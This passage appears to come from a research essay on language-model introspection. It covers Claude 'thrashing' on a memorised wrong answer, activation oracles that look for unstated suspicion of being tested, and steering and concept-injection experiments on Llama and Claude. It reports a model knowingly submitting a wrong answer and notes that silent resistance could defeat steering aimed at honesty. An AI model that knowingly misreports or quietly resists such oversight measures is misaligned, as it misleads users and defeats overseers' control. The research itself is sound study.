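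The second tool, an activation oracle, is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in words. Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic uses one to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. It gives the oracle the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens of a transcript, and another model judges whether the oracle's descriptions mention being evaluated. For the triangle problem, Anthropic applied the oracle to a token in the problem statement, and one of the resulting descriptions was of a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48".

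An oracle, like any language model, can invent a plausible description. But an oracle that simply worked out the problem would be unlikely to produce 48, because the correct answer is 24. The 48 more likely came from something Claude had learned, though not necessarily from the activations themselves. Developers often make oracles by further training a copy of the model under study, and such a copy might have memorised the same wrong answer. The oracle could then have recognised the problem from Claude's activations and supplied the 48 itself.

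Both findings support the view that Claude had memorised 48. The bad label is a good explanation of how, but testing this directly would mean training a second copy with the label corrected and giving it the same problem.

### Variable names and empty lists

Two months later, Anthropic revised its explanation, and it now thinks that memorised sequences in general, not only memorised answers, can cause thrashing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected partners, reports thrashing where there was no wrong label. In some cases the model was writing code and kept writing one variable name when it meant to use another, much as a person might keep typing an old password.

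The second explanation makes thrashing less exotic, because it requires only a habit strong enough to override what the model is trying to write, rather than a reward that contradicts the truth. But all language models have memorised a great many sequences, so it is unclear why thrashing is so rare. Anthropic estimates that it occurs in roughly 0.01 percent of transcripts, and about 70 percent less often in the training of Mythos Preview than in that of Opus 4.6. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was around 0.03 percent. Anthropic does not expect either model to thrash at an appreciable rate outside training.

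In most of these episodes, Mythos Preview recovers and gives the user the correct response, even after several failed attempts in its reasoning. Occasionally it stops trying to get past the wrong word and submits an empty answer, such as a list with no items. This fails the task but shows some control, because the model avoids submitting an answer it knows is wrong. With the triangle, Opus 4.6 submitted an answer it knew was wrong.

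Anthropic has published less about thrashing in later models. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports a thrashing rate 70 percent below that of Opus 4.6 and does not explain the behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives no rate for thrashing in its account of the model's behaviour during training, but it tracks two broader patterns, sustained uncertainty and frustrated outbursts.

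One transcript from Opus 4.8 shows how the broader patterns differ from thrashing. The model was deciding which local network names a program should recognise. It settled on two, called the choice final, and then added a third. It promised to stop second-guessing itself but almost immediately started again, and after several more reversals it returned to the original two. Nelson and Narens give stopping an activity as an example of control, and here the model failed to stop after resolving to. But it never wrote a name that it had just called wrong. Changing its mind was reasonable while the question was still open, though it did so for too long.

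Both patterns were more common early in the training of Opus 4.8 and declined by the end. Anthropic did not penalise the model for expressing uncertainty or frustration, so it believes the model had not just learned to hide them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share weights, describes a similar decline, although this model was more prone to outbursts than to uncertainty. Anthropic remains unsure of the root cause.

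### Other models that reach the right answer and then leave it

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave models short strings of characters from mixed scripts, with no clear request. The models recognised that the prompt was unreadable and often named a sensible response, such as asking for clarification or stopping, but then carried on writing. Some kept returning to their own confusion, some overrode the response they had just proposed, and some repeated a single string until they reached the length limit. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the patterns, so they don't show how common each one is. These prompts had no stored answer, which suggests that a model can get stuck in a loop it has recognised even when no particular memory is causing it.

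Pressure from a user can also lead a model to give an answer that contradicts its own reasoning. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), researchers argued with the model Qwen3-32B over multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which it reasoned its way to the correct option but then gave a wrong one. They measured the model's probability for each letter after it finished reasoning and before it answered, and in 84 percent of these cases the correct letter was still the most probable. The wrong answers were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong letter, and the researchers think late attention to that letter changed the answer.

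The result is puzzling, because the software picks a model's next token from those same probabilities. If the correct letter was the most probable, either something must have differed between the measurement and the run that produced the wrong letter, or chance played a large part in picking the token. The same measurement would still be worth making on Claude. If 24 was much more probable than 48 just before Claude wrote 48, the error must have come from how the software picked the token. If 48 was more probable, as seems likely given how often Claude wrote it, then the network had already given the memorised answer a higher probability, even though the preceding text supported 24.

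### What Claude recognised

The triangle transcript meets several requirements for showing that a model can report a deviation without correcting it. The report and the failure occur in the same run, the report accurately describes what went wrong, and Claude visibly tries to correct it. Few laboratory experiments have all three features.

When Claude first complained about writing 48, its text already contained that number next to a calculation that gave 24. Claude's reading of its own text is enough to explain the complaint, so the transcript does not show that Claude sensed the pull towards 48 in its activations.

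Claude's announcement that it would type 48 is more interesting because it came before the response it described. Claude might have predicted the error from some internal sign of it. But a reader who had seen all the earlier 48s could have made the same prediction, and Claude may have been deciding to type 48 rather than predicting that it would.

Prefilling could help show how much the thrashing depends on the text Claude has already written. Researchers could give Claude's reasoning, up to some point in the thrashing, to a model that had never trained on the mislabelled problem. If that model objected to the 48s and then submitted 24 without trouble, the failure to correct would have to come from Claude's weights. If it also began to thrash, the text would be enough to keep the behaviour going.

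*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) uses a related method. The experimenters secretly replace every occurrence of one word in a model's reply with an unrelated word, then let the model continue. Other models judge separately whether the continuation remarks on the odd word, whether it still answers the question correctly, and whether it becomes incoherent or fixates on the word. This tests only how the model responds to reading the odd word, because the experimenters inserted it and the model has no tendency of its own to write it again.

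How these transcripts were selected also limits what they can show. Anthropic chose the triangle as an illustration, and the Mythos Preview card indicates that recovery is the usual outcome. More importantly, a transcript counts as thrashing only if the model objects to its own output. It would not have counted if Claude had written 48 without comment, or if it had been inclined towards 48 but written 24 without comment. The published rates therefore measure how often complaint and repetition occur together, not how often a model with a memorised wrong answer recognises the error or how often it then corrects it.

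### Whether one slip is enough to cause the next

thezvi offers a deflationary reading of thrashing. A language model continues the text in front of it. If that text shows a writer who means to say one thing and says another, the likeliest continuation is that it will happen again. On this view, Claude's first 48 needs an explanation, but the later ones follow from the pattern it has set. The talk of demons fits too, since a comic monologue about uncontrollable fingers calls for one more slip.

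This reading explains why the episodes go on so long and why the language escalates. It is less able to explain why the "say 48" feature was active before there was any error to continue, or why most episodes end in recovery. The two explanations are compatible, since a memorised sequence could produce the first error and the growing record of errors could make the next one more likely. That would also partly explain why complaining doesn't help, because each complaint adds another mention of the wrong answer to the text from which the model predicts its next word.

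Even if the deflationary reading were entirely right, Claude would still have recognised an error and failed to correct it, because the reading is about why control failed. But it does weaken the strong impression the transcript gives of an author inside the model struggling against an alien force.

### Panic, stubbornness and outrage

Anthropic also looked for internal signs of the distress Claude expressed in the text. In Opus 4.6, it found an SAE latent for panic and anxiety that was active during thrashing, but also in many long stretches of reasoning without expressed distress. Anthropic estimates that this latent played a real part in about 0.5 percent of training episodes, many times the rate of thrashing. A latent for frustration was active in some thrashing transcripts, but also when Claude tried to evaluate an integral and kept arriving at I = I, so neither latent is specific to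 having written the wrong word.

A third latent comes closer. It represents self-deprecating admissions of error, usually for misspeaking or mistyping, and it was active in many of the thrashing transcripts. This suggests that Claude represented its errors as slips rather than mistakes of reasoning. However, such a latent should be active whenever the text contains this kind of admission, and Claude's text contained many.

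Anthropic measured the activation of emotion vectors in Mythos Preview, which are directions in the model's activations that represent emotion concepts, and averaged the measurements over 40 examples of thrashing. Activation of the vectors for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. The vectors for "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern.

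The initial rise would count as activation-based recognition of the error only if it began while the model was still choosing the wrong word. Once the word is in the text, the model can react to it by reading. The published description places the rise at the first wrong answer, which doesn't settle whether it began before or after the word was written.

In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports evidence that the emotion vectors influence behaviour, but cautions that they also respond to the surface wording of a text. A passage in capitals about possessed fingers would probably activate the "outraged" vector even in a model that was only reading it. Comparing the activations during thrashing with those of a model only reading the same text would show how much of the pattern is due to the wording.

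Similar vectors rise when the obstacle is outside the model. In one test, a software tool returned nothing to Mythos Preview on 847 consecutive attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked early and the "desperate" vector built up gradually. In another, the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality and claimed to give up but kept trying, with "desperate" still high. So the emotional pattern seems to accompany repeated failure in general, and is weak evidence of whether the model has lost control of its own output.

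### Whether thrashing could be bad for Claude

Anthropic discusses thrashing in the parts of its cards on model welfare, where it looks for signs that Claude might have experiences that matter morally, though it is uncertain whether welfare applies to Claude. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic interviewed three instances of the model, at least one of which had read a draft of the card. Claude considered thrashing an unusually plausible candidate for a bad experience. One instance described it as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it", and argued that if a system can suffer, one would expect it to suffer when what it computes conflicts with what it is compelled to do.

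The argument deserves to be taken seriously as philosophy, but it is not a first-hand account, because the instance in the interview was not thrashing and had no memory of the training episode. It was commenting on a kind of behaviour, as a human reader of the transcript might. It also described the overriding force as external to the model's reasoning, whereas Anthropic's evidence suggests that the answer was stored in the same weights the model uses to reason. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic adds that the model probably lacks reliable introspective access to its experiences, if it has any.

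The deflationary reading gives us less reason for concern, but still some. If Claude writes about distress because that is the most likely continuation, the words alone are poor evidence that anything feels bad. The emotion vectors are somewhat better evidence, because they can influence what the model does next. But a representation of outrage can influence behaviour without anyone being outraged, just as a novelist's idea of a character's anger shapes the next line of dialogue.

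The complaints have practical value in any case. Anthropic has used signs of negative affect to find and fix badly framed training tasks. In the triangle example, training rewarded the answer 48, while Claude's objections pointed to the faulty label.

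## Llama interrupting itself while it is being steered

An experimenter can switch steering off, unlike the habit that made Claude write 48, so it is easier to tell whether the steering itself interferes with a correction. The best-known steered model is a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic put online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature in the model that was active when it read about the Golden Gate Bridge, and they turned that feature up. When users asked "Golden Gate Claude" how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

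In *golden gate claude, round 1*, the user riceissa (2024) challenged Claude to go ten responses without mentioning the bridge or San Francisco. Claude agreed to try, but soon brought up the winds of the bay area and the city's landmarks. It conceded that it had lost and promised to be extra careful next time, then lost the second round as well. In the third, the user asked where it was, and Claude described the bridge rising between rocky cliffs. It then wrote that it clearly could not resist the subject and supposed it should embrace it.

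Claude's admissions are poor evidence that it noticed anything, even though this looks like knowledge without control. It conceded each loss only after the user pointed it out, and a model that tends to agree with its user would make the same admissions. When the user asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it denied doing so, although its first message had welcomed the user to the bridge. The rules of the game also put the bridge into the text Claude was reading, and the transcript has no unsteered Claude playing the same game for comparison.

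The company's researchers saw a more striking case when they boosted a feature for hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum. Claude alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for writing it. It criticised itself without a user complaining first, but we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

### How the steering experiment worked

McKenzie and colleagues measured how often a steered model interrupts itself without a user complaining, and whether its next attempt is better. They call the successful cases endogenous steering resistance (ESR), where the model recovers from irrelevant steering during a response, even if the steering is still on.

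The researchers gave five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions, darn a sock or fold a fitted sheet. In each run they boosted a randomly chosen SAE latent. They excluded the 100 latents that were most active in the model's normal answer, so that the boosted topic would be irrelevant to the question. They also excluded more abstract latents, such as one for politely rejecting a request, because models are poor at recognising that kind of steering as abnormal. The results therefore apply to steering towards a concrete subject. A vector that made a model slightly more flattering might never cause an interruption.

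The steering stayed on at every token, including while the model tried to correct itself. Steering has no effect if it is too weak and produces gibberish if it is too strong, so for each latent the researchers searched for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100. Individual attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, which means few of them would have scored near 30.

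Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, then split each response into attempts and scored every attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the boosted topic. It counted a new attempt only if the steered model explicitly started again, with words such as "Let me try again". When four other models regraded 1,000 of the responses, the judges agreed 90 to 96 percent of the time on whether a response contained more than one attempt.

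### Calculating probability by standing up

McKenzie and colleagues published a transcript in which they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a latent for lists of body positions. Llama first said that the method depends on the position of the body. It told the reader to stand with both feet together, lean forward with closed eyes, and count how many times they felt a "zap". It went on to a sitting position, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" It said that these methods were not real, apologised, and started again with counting the possible outcomes. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

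The steering still affected the second attempt. One phrase in the apology is garbled, and the new explanation mentions Snell's law, which describes how light bends and has no obvious connection with body positions. So the vector was probably disrupting the text generally as well as pushing it towards one topic.

Llama's report was accurate about the text it had written but did not mention any outside influence. Llama could have made the report without detecting one, because the text already contained advice that any competent reader would reject.

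### How often Llama restarted, and how often that helped

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered responses. In about half of these, the last attempt scored higher than the first, which counted as a recovery, so the model recovered in 3.8 percent of all steered responses. The other four models, a smaller Llama and three Gemmas, restarted in at most 1.2 percent of responses and recovered in less than 1 percent. None of the five restarted in any of 7,892 unsteered responses, so the restarts were not just a verbal habit.

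The most relevant restarts here are the failed ones, the 3.6 percent of responses (about 175) in which Llama announced that it was starting again and then did no better. Most of these are probably accurate reports that led to no correction, although the count doesn't show whether Llama described the fault correctly or whether the first attempt was off topic. Similarly, an attempt counted as a recovery could be better than the first and still be poor.

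Some of the responses without a restart never went off topic, so not all of them were silent failures. First attempts averaged 26.3 points. If on-topic attempts scored about 90, as they did without steering, and off-topic ones scored close to zero, then about seven in ten responses went off topic, and Llama restarted in about a tenth of those. In most off-topic responses, it stayed on the wrong subject to the end or drifted back without saying so.

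The researchers made some choices that could have favoured Llama. They took its latents from layer 50 but added them at layer 33, where they got clearer results, so it is less certain what each vector represented in the model. To check that the result did not depend on SAE latents, they made 62 new vectors from Llama's activations on Wikipedia articles. Llama recovered in 3.6 percent of 278 responses, close to the original rate, but that is only ten recoveries. They also used a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. This may make it easier to leave a topic, though it did not produce many restarts in the smaller models.

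It is unclear why the large Llama stands out. It has the most parameters, but it also has more layers (80, compared with 46 in the largest Gemma) and was trained differently. It dates from December 2024, so its rates are a poor guide to current models.

Recovery also depends on keeping the steering strength within a narrow range. When the researchers applied the same ten strengths to all latents, restarts were most common just below the usual setting, and stronger steering turned the text into repetition. This makes sense because the model has to stray far enough for the disturbance to be detectable but remain coherent enough to recover. However, the peak was only six restarts in about 226 responses (2.7 percent), too few to establish the exact shape of the curve.

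### Whether reading the text is enough

The prefilling control tests whether Llama has to sense the steering to interrupt itself. The researchers supplied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic responses and let Llama continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0 percent of runs with the shortest passages and in 11.3 to 13.5 percent with longer ones. There was no steering to sense in these runs, and the stored keys and values held no trace of any because the software had computed them afresh from the text.

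So text-based recognition is enough to produce the interruptions. This changed how McKenzie and colleagues describe their result. In their first preprint, from February 2026, they wrote that the model corrects itself because it detects a deviation from expected activation patterns. In the summary of the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, they say that the model often restarts because it reads its own off-topic text. Activation-based recognition might still contribute to some restarts, but it isn't needed to explain the prefilling result.

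The control also shows what steering does to the correction.

| | Restarted | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening supplied, no steering | 7.0–13.5% | about 95% |
| Same questions, steering throughout | 2–3% | about 50% |

Without steering, Llama nearly always returned to the question once it had said it was starting again, so its failures under steering can't be due to a general inability to recover from a bad opening. The steering seems to interfere with a means of correction that otherwise works.

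Steering also seems to make Llama less likely to restart, but the evidence for this is weaker. To get long off-topic passages, the researchers had to choose questions on which Llama had not corrected itself early, and the steered runs used those same questions. That is why the steered runs have a restart rate of only 2 to 3 percent instead of 7.4 percent. The choice of questions affects the success rates less, and the 50 percent success rate matches the main experiment.

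Even without steering, Llama explicitly restarted in only about one run in nine. A human writer who found three paragraphs about body positions in an answer on probability would presumably object more often. Llama may have returned to the question without saying so in some of the other runs, but the restart count doesn't include such cases.

The prefilling control removed both the ongoing steering and the effects of earlier steering on the stored keys and values, so the researchers can't tell which did more harm. A useful further test would be to switch off the steering halfway through a response but keep the stored keys and values.

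### Staying on topic after the restart

Once Llama has restarted its answer, its own new sentences may help it stay on topic. A paragraph about counting outcomes makes another sentence about probability more likely, even while the steering vector pushes towards body positions. If this were the whole explanation, an on-topic opening should work equally well whether or not it follows a self-correction.

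The researchers tested this on 447 ESR episodes. They either steered Llama from the start of its answer or gave it an on-topic opening of matched length and steered the continuation. They then compared the text from both conditions with what Llama had written after correcting itself.

| Steered text that the judge scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no supplied opening | 8.7 |
| Continuation of a supplied on-topic opening | 30.4 |
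| Llama's own text after a self-correction | 54.5 |

The supplied opening raised the score by almost 22 points, and the natural correction raised it by almost 46. On-topic text therefore accounts for a little less than half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that ordinary text continuation cannot fully explain why Llama stays on topic.

The other 24 points could come from the text itself rather than from a mechanism that resists the vector. After a natural correction, the text contains both the off-topic passage and an apology that rejects it. A statement that these methods are not real is a strong hint to write something else, and an ordinary on-topic opening contains no such hint. The experiment matched the length of the text but did not control for this hint.

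The choice of episodes may also have inflated the 54.5. If the 447 episodes were all successful recoveries, as the definition of ESR implies, they include runs in which Llama had already been lucky, an advantage the supplied openings did not have. Generating several new continuations from the moment of each apology, with the steering still on, would measure this effect. If the average stayed near 54.5, luck would not be the explanation.

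### Removing 26 latents

To look for an internal cause of the restarts, the researchers paired Llama's normal answers with the wrong questions and searched for SAE latents that responded differently to matched and mismatched pairs. They found 26. During steered responses, they subtracted what each of these latents was adding to the residual stream:

h′ = h − fₖdₖ

where fₖ is the activation of latent k and dₖ is its direction.

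When the researchers removed the 26 latents, restarts fell from 7.4 to 5.5 percent of responses, and recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. First attempts scored about the same as before. When they removed random latents with similar activity instead, restarts and recoveries rose slightly, to 7.9 and 4.2 percent, but chance could explain the increases. So the 26 latents contribute to the behaviour, though about three quarters of the restarts remained without them.

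About half of the remaining restarts still succeeded, so the latents seem to affect whether Llama starts again but not how well it does afterwards. This is some evidence that restarting and doing well afterwards depend on different processes. It does not show that Llama uses the latents to detect the disturbance, because they might instead help it produce the words of an interruption.

The first preprint called the 26 latents "off-topic detectors". AE Studio, where most of the researchers work, likewise presents the result as evidence of dedicated circuits for checking consistency in *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast*. Some of the latents have labels about hesitation or correcting a mistake, but others have labels about document formatting or the acknowledgments sections of academic papers. Eight were more active when the answer matched the question, the opposite of what an off-topic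 detector should do.

The researchers also tried 20 new questions, because they had found and tested the latents on the same 38. Llama recovered in 5.0 percent of about 240 responses. Removing the 18 latents that were more active on mismatched answers lowered this to 3.3 percent, removing the other eight lowered it to 2.9 percent, and removing all 26 lowered it only to 3.8 percent. Each figure represents between 7 and 12 recoveries, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The ICML version calls the latents "self-correction-associated" and does not claim to have found a clear detection circuit. That more cautious description fits the results better.

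In 146 successful corrections, the latents were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in 50 responses that were right the first time. Their activity began to fall before Llama wrote the interruption, and a different group of latents, with labels about apologies and mistakes, began to rise. This timing is suggestive, but the comparison with good answers shows only that the latents respond to off-topic text. Comparing derailed responses that Llama interrupted with derailed responses that it did not would be more informative. If the latents were equally active in both, Llama would contain information about the deviation even when it neither reported nor corrected anything.

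### Telling or training a model to correct itself

When the researchers added one sentence telling Llama to stop and return to the question if it noticed itself straying, restarts rose to 31.7 percent of steered responses. This effect was much larger than that of removing the latents.

| Steered Llama-3.3-70B | Restarted | Recovered | Restarted without improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
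| 26 latents removed | 5.5% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Told to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% | 16.9% |

Llama could evidently recognise many deviations that it normally let pass, so some of the missing restarts in the main experiment reflected its disposition rather than its ability to notice. The proportion of restarts that succeeded was slightly lower, at 47 percent, so with more restarts the instruction also produced many more failures. In about one response in six, Llama announced a fresh start and did no better. These are good cases of a model trying to correct itself and failing, because the prompt had explicitly asked it to get back on track.

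It would help to know how often the same instruction leads an unsteered Llama to interrupt a good answer, because some of the extra restarts may occur simply because the instruction suggests that something is likely to go wrong.

The researchers also tried prompts that told Llama it was being steered and named the latent. All the prompts raised Llama's rate of self-correction, but the instruction to stop and return to the topic worked best. Telling Llama what the disturbance is seems to help less than telling it what to do about it. Prompts that told Llama to ignore the distraction may also have encouraged it to recover quietly, which would not show up in the count of restarts.

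Training had a similar effect on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote examples in which an answer about fractions, say, switches to Roman aqueducts, then includes an admission of the mistake and returns to fractions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on different mixtures of these examples and ordinary answers. They trained it only on the admission and the correct answer, so that it would not learn to go off topic. They then found a new steering strength for each version, so that first attempts remained about equally bad.

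The more examples of self-correction the mixture contained, the more often the model restarted, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. McKenzie and colleagues report on their web page that recoveries rose from 0.4 to as much as 18.3 percent of responses, and say that the model learned both when to try again and how to succeed. The paper's figures don't support the claim that it learned how to succeed, because the extra recoveries came entirely from extra attempts.

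This is less surprising because the examples taught the model to respond to off-topic words, but it never practised writing an answer while being steered. It had also trained on correct answers to the same 38 questions, so it is unlikely to have failed because it didn't know them. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may copy the outward behaviour without the monitoring behind it. They also suggest that steering interferes with the correction however the model came to attempt it, and this explanation fits the prefilling result better. Training a model to detect steering raises the same problem, since better detection does not necessarily bring better control.

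### What counting restarts leaves out

The restart count misses silent corrections and also responses in which the model remarks on its strange answer but never tries again, which would be especially clear examples of reporting without correcting. The true rates of recognition and recovery could both be higher than the published figures.

The broader judge the researchers tried did not solve this. When they compared its ratings with a person's on 40 responses, they found that it had often labelled responses as recoveries when they were not. Some of these had never gone off topic, some were entirely in a language other than English, and others contained a little of the boosted topic throughout. The researchers therefore left its scores out of their main results.

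Silent resistance is quite plausible, because networks can compensate for interference without mentioning it in their output. McKenzie and colleagues mention the "Hydra effect", in which later layers make up for one that an experimenter has disabled. This matters for safety because developers may want to steer a model towards honesty, or away from the suspicion that it is being tested. They could at least see an interruption like Llama's in the text, whereas silent resistance would leave no such sign. The experiments on Llama did not test steering for safety.

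*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, describes a small test that shows what silent resistance might look like. The author asked Gemma 3 models of several sizes what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering them towards "owl". Smaller models were easier to push into the wrong answer, while larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The test used only a few questions and a simple steering method, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make a single steering vector less effective. If so, a model could keep giving the right answer without detecting the steering.

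## Asking Claude to notice and to control a concept in its activations

Llama could recognise its off-topic answers by reading them. Lindsey tested whether Claude can notice a disturbance before it has written anything that reveals it, by asking Claude directly. Lindsey also tested whether Claude can tell a word it meant to write from one that someone else put in its turn, and whether it can strengthen or weaken a concept in its activations on request. The experiments used nine Claude models, the latest of them Claude Opus 4.1, and all nine came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may understate what current models can do.

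### Injecting a concept

Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 words, among them "dust", "poetry" and "aquariums", comparing each with 100 other words:

v(dust) = h(dust) − average of h over 100 other words

Here h is the residual stream at the last token before the model replies to a request to talk about the word, and an injection at strength 2 adds 2v. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used the same recipe for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. The average cosine similarity between pairs of concept vectors was 0.032, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The vectors therefore usually differ enough to tell one concept from another.

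Claude was told in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. It was then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the answer. A trial counted as a success only if Claude answered coherently, said yes, named the right concept, and claimed to detect something before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes answers in which Claude could have identified the concept by reading its own words.

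Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Each combination of layer and strength had 50 trials, so 20 percent means about ten successes, and choosing the best combination slightly inflates the success rate. None of the public Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

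Claude was therefore very cautious. It had read that half of the trials would contain an injection, but it said no in every control trial and in most of the others. As with blindsight, this caution may hide real detection. Lindsey also tested variants of the models that were trained to refuse less. Some of the older models did better with this training, but several variants often reported thoughts that nobody had injected.

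### When the injection is too weak or too strong

At low injection strengths, Claude usually denied noticing an injected concept, sometimes even while the concept was visibly affecting its answer. With the "ocean" vector injected, it wrote that it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

At high strengths, the injected concept dominated Claude's answers. With "vegetables" injected, Claude wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and with "dust" it claimed to see a faint speck. Even stronger injections produced garbled text. When the vector was injected at a later layer, Claude sometimes noticed it only after writing an out-of-place word. In one answer, it began to deny any injection but described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters". It then broke off and correctly said that the injected thought was about amphitheaters. Reading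 the odd word was enough to prompt that correction, as it was for Llama.

To check whether the vectors simply push Claude towards saying yes, Lindsey injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions with the answer no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Claude did not say yes more often. It also remained coherent at strength 2, where it was best at noticing the injection, so its ability to answer ordinary questions was largely intact there. At the strengths that badly disturbed its behaviour, it mostly failed to report the disturbance.

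This differs from the pattern of a patient who knows what is wrong but cannot stop it, though the scoring would have missed some cases of that kind. If Claude had recognised an injection of "dust" but rambled about dust and been unable to stop, the judge would probably have marked the answer incoherent and counted it as a failure.

Lindsey also injected random vectors, which stand for no known concept, at the same size as a concept vector at strength 8. Claude reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named had no discernible pattern. It may have detected the injection but invented the content of the thought.

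Claude relied heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. A model steered without warning would presumably do no better. Another variant of the prompt invited Claude to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming to have detected anything. It still succeeded in 18 percent of trials. Researchers disagree about what such reports reflect.

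Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a newer version with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They injected a concept only while the model read the user's message, and they began the model's answer for it with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model named the injected concept in most trials, whereas its most likely guess without an injection was an elephant. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the result is evidence only about whether the model can identify the concept. It fits Lindsey's suggestion that naming the concept is the easier part.

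### A word that Claude did not mean to say

In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall." Lindsey prefilled Claude's answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Claude usually called it an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the exchange but injected the vector for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude now tended to say it had meant the word and to make up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. In one case it backed away from its own explanation as too strange.

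The visible text was the same both times, so a model that judged the word only by rereading the conversation would have given the same answer. The activations for the sentence differed, and Claude would have begun to work out its reply there. The injected vector came from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, so it resembles a plan to say "bread". If injecting it makes Claude accept the word, Claude must be comparing the word with something it computed earlier. The comparator account describes a similar comparison between a predicted result and an actual one, but here the experimenter has altered the prediction.

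Injecting the vector for the prefilled word reduced apologies more than injecting the vector for an unrelated word. Injecting it after the prefilled word did not have a similar effect. The injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. It was ineffective at the layer that had worked best for detecting thoughts, so Claude probably uses different mechanisms to report a concept and to check whether it meant to say a word.

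A less interesting explanation is that the injection may make the sentence itself seem to be about bread, so that Claude correctly judges "bread" a natural response without consulting any earlier plan. Claude could still copy the sentence accurately during such injections, so it had not lost the wording. But a model might keep the wording in one part of its activations and a distorted meaning in another. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between recomputing the answer from the text and recalling an intention.

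Steering could make this check fail on either reading. When an experimenter steers a model towards bread, the same vector makes the model write about bread and makes bread look intended. A steered model might not report its output as unintended, even if it can detect its own intentions accurately.

A model can also disown a word without correcting it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then prefilled its answer with the option it had rejected. They examined its activations with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates the words an activation makes the model more likely to write, then or later, on average across many contexts. The word "BUT" was prominent in the J-lens results just after the prefilled choice, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected.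 When the prefilled text was factually wrong, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. Since Sonnet 4.5 could evidently reverse a prefilled statement, its failure to do so for preferences looks more like compliance than a loss of control.

### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

To test deliberate control, Lindsey asked each model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, Lindsey told the model not to think about the word. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the activations at each token of the sentence.

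Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums, or threatening a punishment for it, had very similar effects. The statements "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference or none, so the models were responding to more than the presence of "don't".

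In the Claude 3 models, the concept was still present at the last layer, where it could influence the next word. In Opus 4.1 it had faded to baseline by that layer, so the model could represent aquariums without becoming more likely to write about them. Lindsey suspects that more capable models are more confident about which word comes next, and that this confidence overwhelms the representation of aquariums.

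Lindsey points out that none of this requires introspection. Attention carries words from the prompt to later tokens anyway, and the instruction may only mark a word as more or less worth attending to. That would still be a kind of control, but the model could exert it without any information about how strongly it represents the word.

The models were less able to suppress a concept than to strengthen it. When told not to think about a word, most models still represented it more strongly than words that were not in the prompt. People have a similar problem when told not to think about a white bear.

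### Turning a concept up and down in 25 models

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated this test on 25 open-weight models, using 50 sentences and ten concepts. Their baseline was the same sentence with no instruction about what to think. They scored each instruction by how far it moved the concept from that baseline, relative to the normal variation between sentences:

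d′ = (average with instruction − average without) / standard deviation without

They took the score from the layer with the largest effect. They also asked models to think about the concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4, and checked whether the activations followed that order. The table lists five of the models, including the Llama that McKenzie and colleagues steered.

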